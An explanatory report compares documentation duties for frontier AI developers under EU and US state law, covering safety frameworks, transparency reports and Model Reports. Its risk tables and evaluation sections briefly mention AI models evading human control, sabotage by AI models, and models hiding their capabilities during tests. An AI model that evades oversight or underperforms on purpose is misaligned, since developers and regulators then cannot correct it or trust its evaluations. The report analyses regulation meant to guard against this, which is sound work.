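# Documentation requirements for frontier AI developers under AI safety and data protection law

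## Which laws require documents from frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best known. Since 2025, a growing number of laws have required these companies to document how they build, test and release their models. Data protection law already required them to account for the personal data they use. Companies publish some of these documents on their websites, send some to regulators, and keep others on file until a regulator asks for them.

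The documents include safety frameworks, which set out how a company handles severe risks, as well as reports on individual models, summaries of training data, impact assessments and incident reports. The main requirements come from the European Union and three US states: California, New York and Illinois. Congress has passed no equivalent law. A discussion draft would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

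### Why one release triggers several duties

Suppose a San Francisco company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model on text from the web and releases it in January 2027. The training run took 2 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, the usual unit for measuring the computing power used in training. People in the United States and Europe can use the model through a chatbot, and other businesses can pay to build it into their own products.

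California, New York and Illinois law require the company to publish a report on the model on or before release day. By then it must post documentation about its training data for Californians and publish a separate summary of training content for the EU. If it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for model developers, it must also send a confidential report to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. It should already have its data protection paperwork, because it must assess risks to people's privacy before it starts processing their data, which for a language model can mean many months before release.

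Complying with one of these laws does not generally discharge a developer's duties under the others. The three state laws on frontier models, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, each contain a clause that adds the law's duties to those under other law. Article 2(7) of the EU's AI Act similarly leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) unchanged, apart from two narrow exceptions.

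These requirements come from two families of law that regulate different things. AI safety and transparency law regulates a model or the company that develops it. Its duties usually arise from a technical or commercial fact, such as the size of a training run or the launch of a product, and would apply even if the training data contained nothing about any living person. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), lawmakers know too little about the risks to set detailed rules, and the companies hold most of the expertise. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a means of checking it.

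Data protection law regulates the processing of personal data, which covers almost anything a company can do with information about an identifiable person, including collecting, filtering and storing it, and training a model on it. The law applies regardless of the model's size. The GDPR's accountability principle, in Article 5(2), requires a company to comply and to be able to demonstrate that it does, and much of its paperwork exists for that purpose.

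The families overlap somewhat. For example, California's AB 2013, a transparency law about training data, requires developers to state whether their datasets include personal information.

### The laws side by side

The table gives the position in December 2026. "Operations" means the computing operations used to train a model.

| Law | Who must comply | Threshold | Authority | Main dates | Maximum fine |
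|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules on general-purpose models) | Providers that place a model on the EU market | None for basic duties; above 10^25 operations, a presumption of systemic risk | European Commission, through the AI Office | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
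| EU Code of Practice | Providers that sign it | Safety chapter: models with systemic risk | AI Office | In use since August 2025 | None of its own |
| GDPR | Organisations in the EU, and those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor them | None | National data protection authorities | 25 May 2018 | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
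| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | More than 10^26 operations; "large" means revenue above $500 million | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General sues | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available to Californians and released since 1 January 2022 | None | No dedicated authority | 1 January 2026 | None of its own |
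| California privacy regulations | Businesses under the California Consumer Privacy Act | Revenue above $26.625 million, or one of two tests based on trade in personal data | California Privacy Protection Agency; Attorney General | 1 January 2026; rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027; assessments of older processing by 31 December 2027 | $2,663 per violation; $7,988 if intentional or involving children under 16 |
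| New York RAISE Act | As SB 53, for models with a link to New York | As SB 53 | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General sues | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

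The AI Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose AI models. Providers of any such model on the EU market must publish a summary of its training content and keep technical documentation, though some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty. Heavier safety duties apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to be in this category, but the AI Office can exempt a model above that threshold or include one below it, according to a comparison of these laws by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

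Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but the Code gives developers a detailed way to show compliance with the Act. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code's safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, but it has the same duties under the Act and must show compliance by other adequate means.

The three state laws share most of their definitions almost word for word. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the AGORA database's copy of SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can pass the threshold after its base training ends. The revenue test for a large frontier developer uses revenue from the preceding calendar year and includes that of affiliates, so a small laboratory with a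 high-revenue parent company counts as large.

Under these tests, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is presumed to be a systemic-risk model in Europe but is not a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois. Under the three state laws, a frontier developer with $100 million in revenue must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but each law's main penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the state's definitions.

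The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited New York colleges and universities for academic research. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with details of their owners and contact persons, and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. The governor signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the whole article of the statute, so earlier commentary may be out of date.

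Illinois followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed on 6 July 2026 according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, the requirements for a safety framework and an annual independent audit begin on 1 January 2028. The clause on transparency reports has no such delay, so it takes effect with the rest of the act on 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers must also have a disclosure statement on file from January 2027 and renew it every year, compared with every two years in New York. The penalty is $1,000 for each day without one.

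The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since developers of frontier models will operate in those states and everywhere else. That seems right about who must comply. It is less true of what developers must do, because the states still set different deadlines for incident reports and only Illinois requires an audit.

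AB 2013 has the widest reach of California's laws on AI models, with no minimum for computing power or revenue. According to the official digest to the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), AB 2013 requires the developer of a generative AI system to post documentation on the system's training data before making the system, or a substantial modification of it, publicly available to Californians. AB 2013 sets no fine, but the Attorney General could try to enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

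Whether data protection laws apply depends on what an organisation does with personal data. The GDPR applies to a frontier developer anywhere in the world if it offers its chatbot to people in the EU. The fine in the table is the upper tier, for breaches of basic principles such as having a lawful reason to process data. Failing to keep the required records or carry out a required impact assessment falls in a lower tier of €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover. A developer with no written assessment can breach both kinds of requirement, because it will struggle to show that it had a lawful reason to process the data.

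California's privacy regulations apply to for-profit businesses that operate in the state and meet any one of three tests: they exceed the revenue figure in the table; they buy, sell or share the personal information of at least 100,000 residents or households; or they earn at least half of their annual revenue from selling or sharing such information. Every large frontier developer doing business in California will meet the revenue test. The fines are small compared with the European ones, but they apply per violation, so they can add up when a single practice affects many people.

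### What changed in the AI Act in July 2026

Several previously published dates for the AI Act are now wrong because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the Act's remaining rules were due to apply.

Its best-known change postpones the main requirements for high-risk AI systems. For systems used for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring or credit scoring, these requirements now apply from 2 December 2027. For systems that form part of regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. According to the regulation's preamble, the reasons for the delay are late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

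The delay affects frontier developers mostly through their customers. The postponed rules include the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which certain users of high-risk systems must write. For a bank that uses a model to score loan applicants, that duty now begins in December 2027. The developer gets the same extra time only if it builds a high-risk system itself.

The amendment also gave the AI Office more power over AI systems, as distinct from the models inside them. The Office now has exclusive authority over a system when the same company or corporate group develops both the system and the model it is built on, as with a developer's own chatbot. There are exceptions, including for critical infrastructure, regulated products and the administration of justice. The Office is also responsible for AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines.

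New Articles 75a to 75d allow the Office to request information about these systems, inspect premises, copy records and order a company to explain how a system works. The Office can also order a company to retain all the data and documents needed to assess compliance, which gives developers a reason to keep their evidence in order before an investigation starts. A company that does not cooperate faces periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

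The amendment did not change the duties on general-purpose models in Articles 51 to 55, which define systemic risk and require technical documentation, a training summary and safety measures. It also did not change Article 101, which sets the fines for model providers. The delay to the high-risk rules therefore did not give developers more time to prepare their model documentation.

Two smaller changes do affect that paperwork. First, the Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through an implementing act, and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The preamble adds that following a code does not create a legal presumption of conformity. Second, Article 4a lets developers use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. One condition is that the company's GDPR record of processing, its register of what it does with personal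 data, must explain why other data would not be enough.

### Provider, developer and controller

The same company can be a "provider", a "developer" and a "controller" at the same moment, because each word comes from a different law.

Under the AI Act, a provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has another company develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Under the state laws on frontier models, a frontier developer is whoever trains a model above the computing threshold. Under the GDPR, a controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The company in San Francisco trained the model, sells it in Europe and chose which web pages to train on, so it is all three.

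Unlike the other roles, the controller role is tied to a particular activity. A company is the provider of a particular model, whoever uses it, but it may be the controller for one activity and not for another.

If a hospital group in Lyon pays for access to the model and uses it to draft discharge letters from patient records, the hospital is the "controller" because it decided to process those records and for what purpose. The developer is a "processor" because it handles the records on the hospital's behalf and on its instructions. Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract between the two. If this use is likely to put patients' rights at high risk, the hospital must write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), and the developer must help with information that only it holds.

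Suppose the developer keeps the hospital's records and trains its next model on them. Under Article 28(10), it becomes a controller for that use, with a controller's duties. The developer and the hospital could also be joint controllers if they decided on the purpose together. Contracts often describe one party as a processor throughout, but its legal role depends on the facts.

Under the AI Act, the hospital is also a "deployer", an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A customer can become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one. The July 2026 amendment sets out what the original provider must then give the new one, including technical documentation, known limitations and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider had clearly specified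 that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

The laws differ on when they cover a customer that fine-tunes a model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes a provider of the modified version only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning is less likely to bring a company under California's SB 53, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, computing power on the scale of the 10^26 threshold. Under California's AB 2013, "developer" includes a company that substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use. A small firm that retrains a downloaded model and offers it to the public could therefore be a developer under AB 2013 but not under SB 53.

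### Six questions for comparing the documents

It is hard to tell from the documents' names how they relate. California's transparency report and the Code of Practice's Model Report both concern the release of a single model, but California's report is public and the Model Report is confidential. A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and a safety assessment may use the same test results to support conclusions about different people.

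Six questions help identify these differences, though some matter more than others. For example, if two documents have different readers, a developer may be able to write one text and redact it for the wider audience. If the documents cover different risks, the developer may be able to reuse a test result but will need a new analysis.

- What does the document describe? It may be a whole company's procedures, one model, one dataset, one activity involving personal data, or one incident.
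- What triggers it? Common triggers are the release of a model, a training run above a threshold, the start of risky data processing, and the discovery of an incident.
- Whose risk does it concern? The state laws on frontier models deal with catastrophes, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A DPIA deals with the individuals whose data a company processes, and one person's loss of privacy can matter.
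- Who writes it? This depends on the roles above. A developer cannot write its customer's DPIA for it, although it may supply much of the content.
- Who reads it? Readers include the public, the AI Office, state agencies, data protection authorities, independent auditors and businesses that build on the model.
- When is it due, and when must the company update it? Some documents must exist before processing or release begins. Others follow a calendar, such as the three-monthly summaries of risks from internal use that large frontier developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services, and incident reports can be due within hours.

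## Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company-level document that sets out how a developer assesses severe risks from its models, what it does to reduce them and who is responsible. The state laws call it a "frontier AI framework", and the Code of Practice calls it a "Safety and Security Framework". Its methods and commitments usually cover all of the company's frontier models. A report on a single model then records what the company found when it applied those methods.

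METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer, defines a risk tier for cyberattacks, meaning a level of capability that calls for extra precautions. A model reaches this tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that would stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of customers who want to use its advanced hacking abilities.

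The company can write all of this before the model exists. The report on a particular model should state whether that model solves the challenges half the time.

### What the state laws require

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. According to AGORA's copy of the law, the document must describe how the developer approaches ten topics:

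- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing whether a model has them
- applying mitigations based on the results
- reviewing the results and mitigations before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
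- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff follow these processes
- managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

SB 53 leaves the substance of a safety framework to the developer. For example, the developer must explain how it sets its capability thresholds, but the law does not set those thresholds or prescribe safeguards for models that cross them.

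The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Since the law applies from the start of a large enough training run, a developer may need a framework well before it has a model to release.

New York's RAISE Act lists the same ten topics. The New York State Senate's text requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each one, where California's uses "approach". METR infers that New York frameworks must be more detailed. The statute does not specify how much more, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that a new state office has the power to make rules, which could clarify this.

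Illinois' SB 315 repeats California's wording and requires an annual audit of whether the developer has complied. A developer that wants one framework for all three states should therefore write it to New York's level of detail.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The Code is more specific about how a company should reach its decisions. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to say in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable and justify their criteria.

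For each of the main risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the current model's abilities, so that the company has a plan for stronger models. The framework must outline the mitigations for each tier and estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far. The company must also leave a safety margin when it compares a model with its criteria, because tests can underestimate a model's abilities and users can find ways around safeguards.

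The company must not proceed until the risks are acceptable. It may have to delay a release, restrict access or recall a model. SB 53 has no such rule, so under that law a developer has to hold back a model only if its own framework requires it.

The framework must also specify which events trigger quick tests during development. METR's example lists several, including each doubling of "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for more efficient training methods) and any decision to give the model new tools.

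SB 53 requires developers only to describe their internal governance practices. The Code requires them to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking risk. Under the Code, it is generally enough for a board committee to oversee risk, the executives who run research or products to manage it, another executive with no role in those areas to monitor it, and an internal audit function or similar body to provide assurance.

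Signatories must reassess the framework every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if a serious incident or anything else casts doubt on it. The reassessment must cover any failure to follow the framework and the reasons for it. Each new version needs a number, a date and a list of changes.

The deadlines are also tighter than California's. A signatory must give its framework final internal approval within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the test for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before placing that model on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office the unredacted text.

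### Which risks the frameworks must cover

The three state laws define catastrophic risk the same way. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the final text of SB 315, keeps California's harm thresholds. The Code requires every signatory to assess four named risks and search for others.

| Risk | State laws | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon | A model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons easier to develop |
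| Cyberattacks | A model carries out an attack without meaningful human oversight | A model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by people who use it |
| Other serious crimes | A model, without meaningful human oversight, does what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it | Not listed separately |
| Loss of control | A model evades the control of its developer or user | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
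| Harmful manipulation | Not listed | A model enables the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers |
| Other risks | Not covered | Any other systemic risk that the company identifies, including risks to fundamental rights |
| Minimum harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | No fixed number; the risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale |

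The Code and the state laws differ most clearly on manipulation. If a model helped a political group mislead millions of voters, the Code would cover the risk, but the state laws would cover it only if the campaign also led to deaths or property damage on the required scale through one of the listed routes. The state laws do cover one form of deception, since their list of crimes includes theft by false pretences. An unsupervised model that tricked a bank out of more than $1 billion could therefore meet the definition.

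The two cyber entries cover different cases. If a criminal group uses a model to help plan and direct an attack on a power grid, that falls under the Code's cyber risk. It appears to fall outside California's definition, which covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A developer that tests only how well its models attack on their own could therefore comply with California law and still have a gap in its European framework.

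The single-incident rule also narrows the state laws, so ten thousand separate frauds that together cost $2 billion would probably not count. The laws also exclude harm from information that a model provides if substantially similar information is already publicly accessible elsewhere.

### Adapting a framework for the other regime

Suppose the San Francisco company's California framework includes this sentence: "We test new models for the ability to help create biological weapons, and we apply stronger safeguards to any model that exceeds our threshold." With some explanation of the threshold and the safeguards, this could be enough to comply with SB 53.

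To meet the Code, the company would need to say how it measures the ability and what the next tier is. It would have to explain why the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable and state the remaining safety margin. It would also need to estimate when a model might reach the next tier and say whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead.

The company would then need new sections on manipulation, on attacks in which people use the model as a tool, and on how it identifies other systemic risks. If the same executive runs research and monitors its risks, the company might also have to change its management structure.

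Going from the Code to California takes less new analysis. The Code already requires signatories to deal with weight security, outside evaluators and incidents, so much of the material will exist. The company should still check each of the ten topics, particularly these:

- It must publish the framework itself. The Code requires only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.
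- It must explain how it handles catastrophic risk from using its models internally, and how it decides that a modified model needs a new transparency report.
- It must cover the crimes in the state definition, such as theft by an unsupervised model, which the Code does not list separately.
- It must describe how it protects the weights of all its unreleased frontier models. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is already free to download.

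METR revised its template in a similar way. The August 2025 version drew mainly on the Code. In November METR updated it to account for SB 53, added a section on reports about internal use, and included a key showing which passages came from which law. A company with a combined framework could usefully include a similar key, so that its staff would know which promises they can change without affecting compliance elsewhere.

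### Frameworks that companies have published

Anthropic published its *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI models, and loss of control over them. It sets out a tiered system for evaluating models for these risks and describes the company's approach to mitigating them. It also explains how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to safety incidents.

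Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. The state penalties apply when a developer breaks its frontier AI framework, so they probably do not cover a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to such a promise.

Other companies' frameworks, which predate SB 53, differ in how they treat manipulation. Google DeepMind added it to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and leaves persuasion to other company policies. It came out before the final Code and would not, on its own, meet the Code's requirement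 for manipulation tiers.

### What happens if a company breaks its framework

In California, New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a civil penalty, even if nobody is harmed. If a framework says that outside experts will test every new model for biological risks before release, skipping the test for one model is a violation. Telling the public that the test took place would be a second violation, because the laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework. The laws exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

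A developer can change its commitments if it explains why. It has 30 days to publish a material change, so people outside the company could rely on a commitment that no longer applies for several weeks.

In the EU, by contrast, breaking a framework is not in itself an offence, because the Code has no fines of its own. A breach could still be evidence that the company has failed to assess or reduce systemic risks as Article 55 of the AI Act requires, and the Commission can fine the company for that failure. The AI Office holds the framework's full text, so it can compare the company's conduct with commitments that may never be made public.

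### Whether the laws reward vague promises

Penalizing companies for breaking promises gives them a reason to make fewer. Suppose one developer promises outside experts four weeks to test each new model, while another promises to seek "appropriate external input". If both allow two weeks, only the first has clearly broken its framework, so the developer that made the more careful commitment faces the greater legal risk.

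Under the statutes, a developer can also face a penalty for failing to publish a *compliant* document, so a framework with almost nothing on one of the ten topics could itself be a violation. But a general description may be enough to show how a company "approaches" a topic, and SB 53 does not require any particular number, test or deadline. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

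The objection is therefore fairly strong against California's current law. It is weaker against New York's, which requires a detailed framework, and weaker still against the Code, because a signatory cannot define a measurable tier in purely general terms. But companies choose their own tiers under the Code, and the Code often requires only what is "appropriate". A company could set a precise threshold so high that its models are unlikely to reach it for years, and the AI Office would have to judge whether the company's justification was good enough.

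### Why data protection law has no close equivalent

The GDPR does not require a company to publish a framework of this kind. Its closest equivalent is the general duty to show compliance. Under Article 24, a company acting as a controller must adopt data protection policies where proportionate, but it does not have to publish them or routinely send them to a regulator.

The GDPR contains the rules companies must follow, whereas the state laws leave companies to propose their own. Under the GDPR, for example, a company cannot decide for itself what counts as a lawful reason to process personal data. The GDPR also applies to each processing activity separately, so its main risk document, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), covers a particular activity or a set of similar ones.

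The nearest equivalent to a safety framework in data protection law is probably a set of binding corporate rules under Article 47 of the GDPR. These are company-wide commitments, approved by a data protection authority, that allow a corporate group to transfer personal data outside the EU. They are optional and deal mainly with those transfers.

A safety framework can still create data protection duties. If the company in San Francisco adopts METR's example and checks the identity of customers who want advanced hacking tools, it may collect passports or other personal documents. For customers in the EU, it will need a lawful basis for processing these documents, an entry in its record of processing and possibly a DPIA. The privacy team should see the framework before the company publishes it, because after publication the company could face a penalty for not carrying out the checks.

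## Safety evaluations, system cards and model reports

A developer commits to tests in its safety framework and reports the results in documents about specific models. The names of these documents are easy to confuse.

An evaluation is a test of a model. A developer might give the model 100 hacking challenges and count how many it solves, or ask biologists to rate the advice it gives them. A system card is the developer's published account of a model and usually reports the results of many evaluations. The developer decides most of what goes into it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is over 200 pages long and covers subjects that no frontier AI law requires, such as the model's welfare.

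The developer has less freedom with the other two documents. State law sets the minimum contents of the public transparency report, and the Code of Practice does the same for the confidential Model Report.

The same evaluation can appear in all three documents. SB 53 allows a transparency report to be part of a system card. Anthropic's card includes three details that SB 53 requires: a link to a support page, a link to the company's rules on prohibited uses, and a statement that the model produces only text.

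### What the transparency report and the Model Report must contain

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to provide seven basic facts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Large frontier developers must also provide four summaries about risk. Both lists are in the State of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. METR treats the risk summaries as the same in all three states.

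The table compares these fields with the Model Report, using the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code. "Shared" means that one passage could meet both requirements. "Partly shared" means that the documents draw on the same facts, but one needs more detail or covers different risks.

| Field | State transparency report | Model Report | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | All frontier developers | Not listed | Unique to state laws |
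| A way for people to contact the developer | All frontier developers | Not listed | Unique to state laws |
| Release date | All frontier developers | Not listed | Unique to state laws |
| Supported languages | All frontier developers | Not listed | Unique to state laws |
| Types of output, such as text or images | All frontier developers | Part of a general description of what the model can do | Partly shared |
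| Intended uses | All frontier developers | Past and expected uses, including in building or checking other models | Shared |
| Restrictions on use | All frontier developers | Restrictions that reduce risk, and topics the model should refuse | Partly shared |
| Risk assessments | Large developers: summary | How the company identified, modelled and estimated each risk | Partly shared |
| Results of the assessments | Large developers: summary | All relevant results, with methods, scoring and sample outputs | Partly shared |
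| Outside evaluators | Large developers: extent of their involvement | Their available reports, the access they had and why the company chose them | Partly shared |
| Other steps taken under the framework | Large developers: summary | All safety and security mitigations | Partly shared |
| Architecture and training | Not listed | High-level description | Unique to Model Report |
| Versions of the model | Not listed | How their risks and safeguards differ | Unique to Model Report |
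| Intended behaviour | Not listed | The principles the model should follow, and its standing instructions (the "system prompt") | Unique to Model Report |
| Why the risk is acceptable | Not listed | Detailed justification, safety margins and how the company decided to go ahead | Unique to Model Report |
| Plans for the next six months | Not listed | How the company intends to develop the model and its safeguards | Unique to Model Report |
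| Wider changes in risk | Not listed | Developments such as a much more efficient training technique | Unique to Model Report |

Under SB 53, a frontier developer with $100 million in revenue could publish a one-page transparency report that does not mention any danger. A large frontier developer must summarise its risk assessments, but the law does not specify in how much detail.

SB 53 also contains no separate requirement to test each model. METR argues that the matching clause in Illinois, which requires developers to publish the assessments called for by their frameworks and the outcomes, in effect requires them to carry out those assessments. That seems right for any test a company has promised in its framework, but the clause helps less where a company has promised little, because it covers only assessments made under the framework.

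The Model Report must contain much more because the AI Office has to be able to check the company's reasoning. For each relevant evaluation, the company must describe the tasks and the scoring, and compare the scores with human performance where that makes sense. It must also include at least five samples of inputs and outputs, chosen at random so that the company can't pick the most reassuring ones. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

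The company must estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, in words or numbers. It must compare the risk when its safeguards are in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. It must then justify its conclusion that the risk is acceptable and state which foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion.

Both reports are due by the time of release. But if the AI Office considers that a company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full Model Report up to 15 business days late. It must still send an interim version without delay, giving its reasons for releasing the model and any wider changes in risk, though the details of the tests can wait for the full report.

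### One evaluation in each document

Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use, while Mythos 5.1 has fewer restrictions on biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted users.

The biological evaluations include two long virology tasks, which Anthropic developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. The tasks test whether a model, working through many steps, can design a complex process for acquiring a dangerous virus. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other.

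Anthropic concluded from these results and other tests that the model may have crossed a threshold it calls CB-1. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic had already treated earlier models as crossing this threshold. It therefore applied safeguards, including classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges), access controls, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and protection against theft of the model's weights. It judged the remaining risk low but not negligible.

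For the state laws, a large frontier developer could turn all of this into a few sentences:

"We tested whether the model could plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two tasks, above the level of 0.80 that we consider notable. We therefore treat the model as able to help someone make a known biological weapon, and we block such requests. Three outside organisations helped us to develop the tasks."

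The last sentence needs careful wording because helping to develop a test is different from running it. A summary that doesn't distinguish the two could breach SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

The Model Report would need several additions. Anthropic's Model Report is confidential, so the following describes only what the Code requires, not what the company sent.

The company would have to explain its elicitation method, meaning how testers tried to bring out the model's full abilities. Under the Code, testers must be at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model, and must reduce the risk that the model hides what it can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers, lists relevant details such as flexible limits on how much text a model can produce and results based on five attempts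 at a task.

It would also have to state clearly which version of the model was tested. A model that refuses to answer will score badly on a virology test even if it has the knowledge. Anthropic explains in one passage that several of its scores therefore come from an earlier, "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, and that even this version sometimes refused. Another passage states that the evaluations used the final version. The passage with the scores of 0.81 and 0.87 does not specify the version. That omission is probably acceptable to a reader of a system card, but a Model Report must compare scores across versions.

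The largest addition would be the argument that the risk is acceptable. In its card, Anthropic refers readers to a separate Risk Report from August 2026 for why it considers the remaining risk low. That report covers all the company's models as of 15 July and discusses its safeguards in depth. To meet the Code, the company would need to make the argument for this particular model, state its safety margin and identify the conditions under which it would no longer consider the risk acceptable. One such condition might be that someone finds a reliable way around the classifiers. If the AI Office already had the Risk Report, the company could refer to it instead of repeating it.

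A score slightly above 0.81 would not change Anthropic's decision on CB-1, because the company already treats Mythos 5.1 as dangerous in this respect. The safety margin matters more for CB-2, the threshold for a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds of weapon. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 falls short of that threshold.

That conclusion rests partly on ratings from experts who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. The scale ran from 0, for no help beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. No expert gave the model a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

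The panel was small and its ratings differed widely, which leaves room for disagreement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, recommends that Anthropic develop new CB-2 evaluations with third parties, run more tests with human participants and conduct independent risk assessments. Under state law, a developer could summarise the ratings and its conclusion, but the Code would also require it to explain why this evidence leaves a sufficient margin.

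The virology result would add little to a data protection impact assessment, because it contains no information about the people whose data the company processed.

### Outside evaluators

SB 53 does not require a developer to use outside evaluators. A large frontier developer must report how far third parties were involved. If none were, it can say so and still comply, unless its framework promised otherwise. The law does not define a third-party evaluator or set a test of independence.

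The Code normally requires independent external evaluators for each systemic risk. They must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, and must reach their conclusions free from its control. They also need expertise in that risk, experience of testing models and suitable information security.

A company does not need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. The second is when the company searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

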